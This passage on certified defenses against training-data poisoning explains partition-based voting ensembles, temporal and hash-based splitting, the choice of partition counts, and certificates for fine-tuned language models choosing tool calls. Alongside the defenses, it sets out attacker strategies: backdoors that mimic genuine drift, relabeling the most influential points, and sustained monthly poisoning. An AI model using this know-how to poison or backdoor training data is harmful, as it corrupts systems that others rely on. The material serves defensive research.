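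The main reply is that the attacker has to start earlier and stay active, which gives the defender more time to notice. To change a prediction certified against an earliness of 8, an attacker must have tampered with data from at least nine months before the end of collection. If the data is divided by a hash of its content instead, an attacker who can post unlimited data needs only a day.

Once the defender finds the poison and knows when it arrived, temporal aggregation makes the damage easier to repair. An attack in months 9 and 10 affects at most two models if n is 1. The defender can retrain those two on cleaned data and keep the rest. Under a content hash, the same attack could require retraining every model.

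Once an attack ends, even undetected poison eventually stops affecting the vote. With n = 1 and k = 24, data from a given month has no effect 24 months later. In general this takes k + n − 1 periods. But in a model that keeps learning, poison may fade without ever disappearing. Bose and colleagues give the example of a running average in which each new data point gets a fixed weight. If that weight is 1%, each new point reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 1%, so a poisoned point loses half its influence after 69 more points but always keeps some.

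All this helps only if someone is looking for poison and can recognize it. Hu and Duan explain that when a model learns from a series of tasks, an attacker who shifts the data in a consistent direction often enough can make the shifts statistically indistinguishable from genuine changes between tasks. Their theory allows a defense against an attacker who poisons a fixed share of tasks indefinitely, but only if the poison is random noise of limited size with no consistent direction. A backdoor has a consistent direction because the attacker teaches the model the same false pattern every time.

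Temporal aggregation therefore suits a defender who keeps reliable dates, regularly audits new data, and works on a subject that changes slowly enough for last year's models to remain useful. It offers little protection against a website owner who posts poison every month unnoticed. Splitting the data by supplier would limit that owner to a single vote.

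## How many partitions to make, and when to combine two rules

Whichever rule the defender uses, they still have to choose the number of partitions, k. More partitions raise the ceiling of k/2 on the certificate, but each base model then gets less data and votes less reliably. If the winning class gets a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_2$, then, ignoring ties and rounding,

$$\rho \approx \frac{k\,(p_1 - p_2)}{2}$$

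Doubling the number of partitions, k, increases the certificate only if the winning class keeps more than half of its lead in vote share. For example, a lead of 40 percentage points with 50 partitions gives a certificate of 10. With 100 partitions, the certificate is larger than 10 only if the lead is more than 20 points.

### Certified results for different numbers of partitions

Levine and Feizi tested three values of k on CIFAR-10 in their original experiments. The table shows the results.

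| Tampering covered | Partitions | Base model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions and removals | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Insertions and removals | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Insertions and removals | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| Falsified labels only | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| Falsified labels only | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
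| Falsified labels only | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

Against insertions and removals, more partitions made the median certificate smaller. A certificate of 9 with 50 partitions requires a lead of 18 votes, or 36% of the total. With 250 partitions, a lead of 18 votes is only 7.2% of the total, but the median lead was about 4%. With 1,000 partitions, the ensemble misclassified more than half of the images even without an attack, so there is no median certificate.

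More partitions helped against falsified labels in every case. Because the base models shared features, a base model could reach 76% accuracy with just 50 labels. With 50 partitions, the median certificate was already at its maximum of 25, and only more partitions could raise it.

The best k also depends on how hard the task is. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions cut the average base model's accuracy from 77% to 50%, yet the median certificate against insertions and removals rose from 448 to 509. The winning class's lead shrank from about 75% of the votes to 34%, but it grew in number of votes because there were 2.5 times as many. On the traffic signs, going from 50 to 100 partitions lowered the median from 20 to 4. That task has 43 classes, so with 100 partitions each base model was trained on only about nine examples of each class on average.

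A median can hide what happens with larger attacks. Fifty partitions can never certify a prediction against 30 inserted images, because the ceiling is 25. With 250 partitions, the ensemble can still certify the images on which its models strongly agree. A defender who wants to withstand r insertions or removals needs roughly

$$k \geq \frac{2r}{p_1 - p_2}$$

partitions. For 20 points and a lead of half the votes, that is 80 partitions, provided that the lead is still that large when the data is split 80 ways.

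### Estimating the largest useful number

Wang and Feizi suggest a rule of thumb for how many partitions a defender can make without losing much accuracy. The defender divides the size of the data set by the number of examples one model needs to come close to the target accuracy. If a model needs 5,000 photographs, a data set of 50,000 supports about ten partitions.

The reasoning is that voting cannot make up for weak base models. The ensemble of 16 models described earlier was only 18% accurate on photographs in 1,000 classes, because a model trained on a sixteenth of the data was right only about 11% of the time. On an easier task, where the right class only had to be among 100 guesses, the 16 models scored 83% and the single model 97%.

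The defender can test a value of k by training one base model on 1/k of the data. For 16 partitions, this took Wang and Feizi about 0.2 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for the whole ensemble. The defender should run this test on trusted data because k, like a hash key, must not depend on data that the attacker may have changed.

Training many models need not take more computation than training one, since each training point goes to only one model. Wang and Feizi also divided the width of each network layer by the square root of k. Training all 16 narrow networks took less time than training the single large one, which took 5.3 hours. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, because every model has to process every image.

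### When there are too few labels to divide

The graph on which Gosch and colleagues ran out of labels is Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign each paper to one of seven fields. With 281 partitions, the ensemble could in theory withstand 140 falsified labels, but a base model with only four labels is trained on examples of at most four fields.

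Using 80 partitions cut accuracy from about 79% to near 40%, even though each partition had about ten labels. With 100 partitions, accuracy was just over 20%, not far above the 14% that random guessing would give if the seven fields were equally common.

Gosch and colleagues largely solve this problem with self-training, in which each base model creates extra labels for itself. The method first spreads the labels in a partition along citations to neighboring papers and keeps the 50 most confident guesses for each field. It then trains a network on these labels, adds the network's most confident predictions to them, and trains again. This usually restored accuracy to 70–80%.

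The certificate remains valid because each base model creates labels using only its own partition and trusted data. One falsified label may produce many wrong labels in its partition, but it changes only one vote. The method assumes that linked papers tend to belong to the same field. In tests on artificial networks, it began to help when about 60% of links joined items of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did.

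To defend against attacks on the citations themselves, Gosch and colleagues add artificial links between papers that a base model assigns to the same field. On Cora-ML, using more than about 30 partitions without these links made the ensemble less accurate than a network that ignores citations. Adding the links made 800 partitions usable.

### When the starting model already knows most of the task

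A hundred examples per partition can be enough if the base models start from a pretrained model. Ghitu and Wicker tested this on tool calling, in which a language model answers a request by choosing an outside program, such as a payment service. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 partitions of 100, then fine-tuned a copy of the open 1-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 on each. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, versus 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Training and setting up all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

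The median certificate was 249, just below the ceiling of 250 and equal to about 0.5% of the training examples. It covers attacks that make the ensemble produce a particular different, valid tool call, which can take more changes than altering the answer in any way. In the earlier vote of 31 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for "fox", with ties going to "cat", changing ten votes is enough to make "dog" win, but making "fox" win takes 13. The ordinary certificate is therefore 9, while the certificate against "fox" is 12.

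The median appears to include wrong answers, which made up about a third of the total, so a high median does not mean that most answers were both correct and certified. If it does include them, the published figures guarantee only that at least 17% of the test requests had a correct answer and a certificate of 249 or more. The actual share is probably higher, because models tend to agree more when they are right.

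On one graphics processor, which had to run the 500 models one after another, the ensemble took 150 seconds to produce an answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel could reduce this to 0.3 seconds, but it would require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation in the earlier ones. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

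As with any ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data.

Longer text is harder to certify because the certificate has to hold for every token. Ghitu and Wicker measured this for three language models trained on the human-preference data mentioned earlier, which was split into 20 partitions. The table shows how much of each answer was guaranteed to stay the same.

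| Model | First token certified, 1 change | First token certified, 9 changes | Average certified tokens, 1 change | Average certified tokens, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 94.6% | 45.5% | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.3% | 9.6% | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 91.8% | 22.5% | 6.3 | 0.5 |

For OLMo, adding the run-off vote raised the share of first tokens certified against nine changes from 45.5% to 62%, but the average certified length was still less than one token. Tool calls suit this defense better because a few words determine the whole action, and many models can output exactly the same ones.

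### Certifying the base models as well as the votes

The assumption that one false label controls a base model's vote may be realistic for a model trained on 50 images, but it is very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, does not make this assumption.

For the infinitely wide networks studied, a class's score is the sum of the weights of the training images with that label. The weights depend on the images but not on their labels. Relabeling a "cat" image of weight w as "dog" therefore lowers the "cat" score by w and raises the "dog" score by w, which narrows the gap by 2w. The attacker does best by relabeling the images with the largest weights first. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 8, and the largest weights among the "cat" images are 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. Relabeling the first three images narrows the gap by 7.4, and relabeling the fourth narrows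 it by another 1.8, so the attacker needs four false labels.

With more than two classes, finding the exact number for a particular target class is too slow, so EnsembleCert uses a lower bound. The certificate is still valid because a lower bound never overstates what the attacker needs.

The next step is to find the fewest false labels that could overturn the vote. Suppose five base models vote 4 to 1 for "cat" over "dog", and "cat" wins ties. The attacker has to switch two of the four "cat" models to "dog". If the four models take 30, 45, 60 and 80 false labels to switch, the smallest successful attack uses 30 + 45 = 75, so the certificate is 74. A certificate based on the votes alone would be 1.

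An attacker might also change fewer labels by switching a "cat" model to a third class, which narrows the gap by one vote instead of two. EnsembleCert considers these options too. The calculation is a version of the knapsack problem, which here means choosing items that reach a target value with the least total weight, and a computer can solve it exactly in reasonable time.

A few partitions can give a larger certificate than many, because the certificate is roughly the number of models the attacker has to switch multiplied by the number of false labels needed to switch each one. With ten times as many partitions, the attacker has to switch about ten times as many models. If each model takes only a tenth as many false labels to switch, the certificate stays the same. It shrinks if the models trained on smaller partitions are even easier to switch or agree with one another less often. But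 if one false label is enough to switch a model regardless of partition size, more partitions are better.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues observed both patterns when they varied regularization, a training setting that stops a model from fitting individual labels too closely. On CIFAR-10 with weak regularization, the median certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. With strong regularization, it fell from 219 with 10 partitions to 173 with 1,000, the result described earlier. If all 10 models agree, the attacker has to switch five or six of them, so a certificate of 219 corresponds to about 40 false labels per model. On MNIST, the drop was much larger, from 356 with 12 partitions to 82 with 1,200.

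These comparisons all use the same type of base model, while Levine and Feizi used a different type to certify a median of 392 with 1,000 partitions. Their median is also stricter because it counts misclassified images as failures, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues include only correctly classified images. The new results therefore show that some models don't need heavy partitioning, but they don't show that ten partitions give the largest possible certificate.

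The best number of partitions may sometimes be one. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single networks trained on all the data, and these had much higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same type of network. On CIFAR-10, some of a single network's predictions were certified against 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set, while an ensemble of 1,000 models certified by votes alone can never be certified against more than 500.

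Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried EnsembleCert on ordinary finite networks, with a looser method for certifying each model. It still improved on counting votes, but the calculation was so slow that they used only a few partitions. Even for infinitely wide networks, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took from about 5 seconds with 50 partitions to almost two minutes with 500. Against attackers who insert points, a defender still has to rely mainly on the votes.

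### Combining collection time with a content hash

A defender may worry both about an attacker who floods one month with poison and about one who slips in a few points throughout the year. One ensemble can protect against both if the defender first divides the data by month and then hashes each month's data into several parts. With 12 months, numbered from 0 to 11, and five parts per month, the rule for a point x is

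$$\text{partition of } x = 5 \times \text{month}(x) + \big(h(x) \bmod 5\big)$$

which gives 60 base models. The rule is valid if the dates are reliable, because a point's partition depends only on its own date and content.

An inserted or removed point affects one model, and a poisoned month affects five. By the general theorem of Gosch and colleagues, a prediction is safe as long as

$$\text{inserted} + \text{removed} + 5 \times \text{poisoned months} \;\leq\; \rho$$

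where the points counted separately are those outside the poisoned months. If the models vote 50 to 10 and ties go to the winner, $\rho$ is 20. The prediction then survives 20 inserted or removed points, or unlimited tampering in any four months, or a mixture such as ten points and two months.

The table compares this with simpler rules, again with ties going to the winner, and on the assumption that altering a point does not change its date.

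| Rule | Data per model | Votes | Points inserted or removed | Points altered | Months poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per month | 1/12 | 10 to 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Content hash only, 60 models | 1/60 | 50 to 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Five models per month | 1/60 | 50 to 10 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Five models per month, less agreement | 1/60 | 42 to 18 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

If the winner keeps the same share of the votes, the combined rule certifies five times as many inserted or removed points as one model per month does, and the same number of months. The gain for altered points is smaller because an altered point can move to another part of its month and so affect two models.

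However, each model gets only a fifth as much data. If this lowers the vote to 42 to 18, as in the last row, the certificate for points is still three times as large as with one model per month, but the certificate for months falls from four to two. A defender who worries only about short attacks has no reason to divide the months further. One who worries only about scattered points would do better with the content hash alone, since each model would then train on data from across the year and the models would probably agree more often.

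Combining rules works well here because each point belongs to a single month. It works less well when one unit of attack spans several of the other, as with users who post all year. If the defender divides each month's data among five groups of users instead of hashing its content, a user who posts every month contributes training data to 12 of the 60 models, so a vote of 50 to 10 certifies against only one such user. If the defender instead divided the data only by user, into 60 groups, the same vote would certify against 20 users.

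When the attacker can tamper with two kinds of data, the defender can pair the partitions, as Gosch and colleagues do for labels and citations, instead of making every combination. With ten partitions of each, pairing gives ten models. If all ten agree and ties go to their answer, the vote certifies five changes of either kind. Training a model on every combination would take 100 models, and each label or citation would affect ten of them, so by the general theorem a unanimous vote would still certify only five changes.
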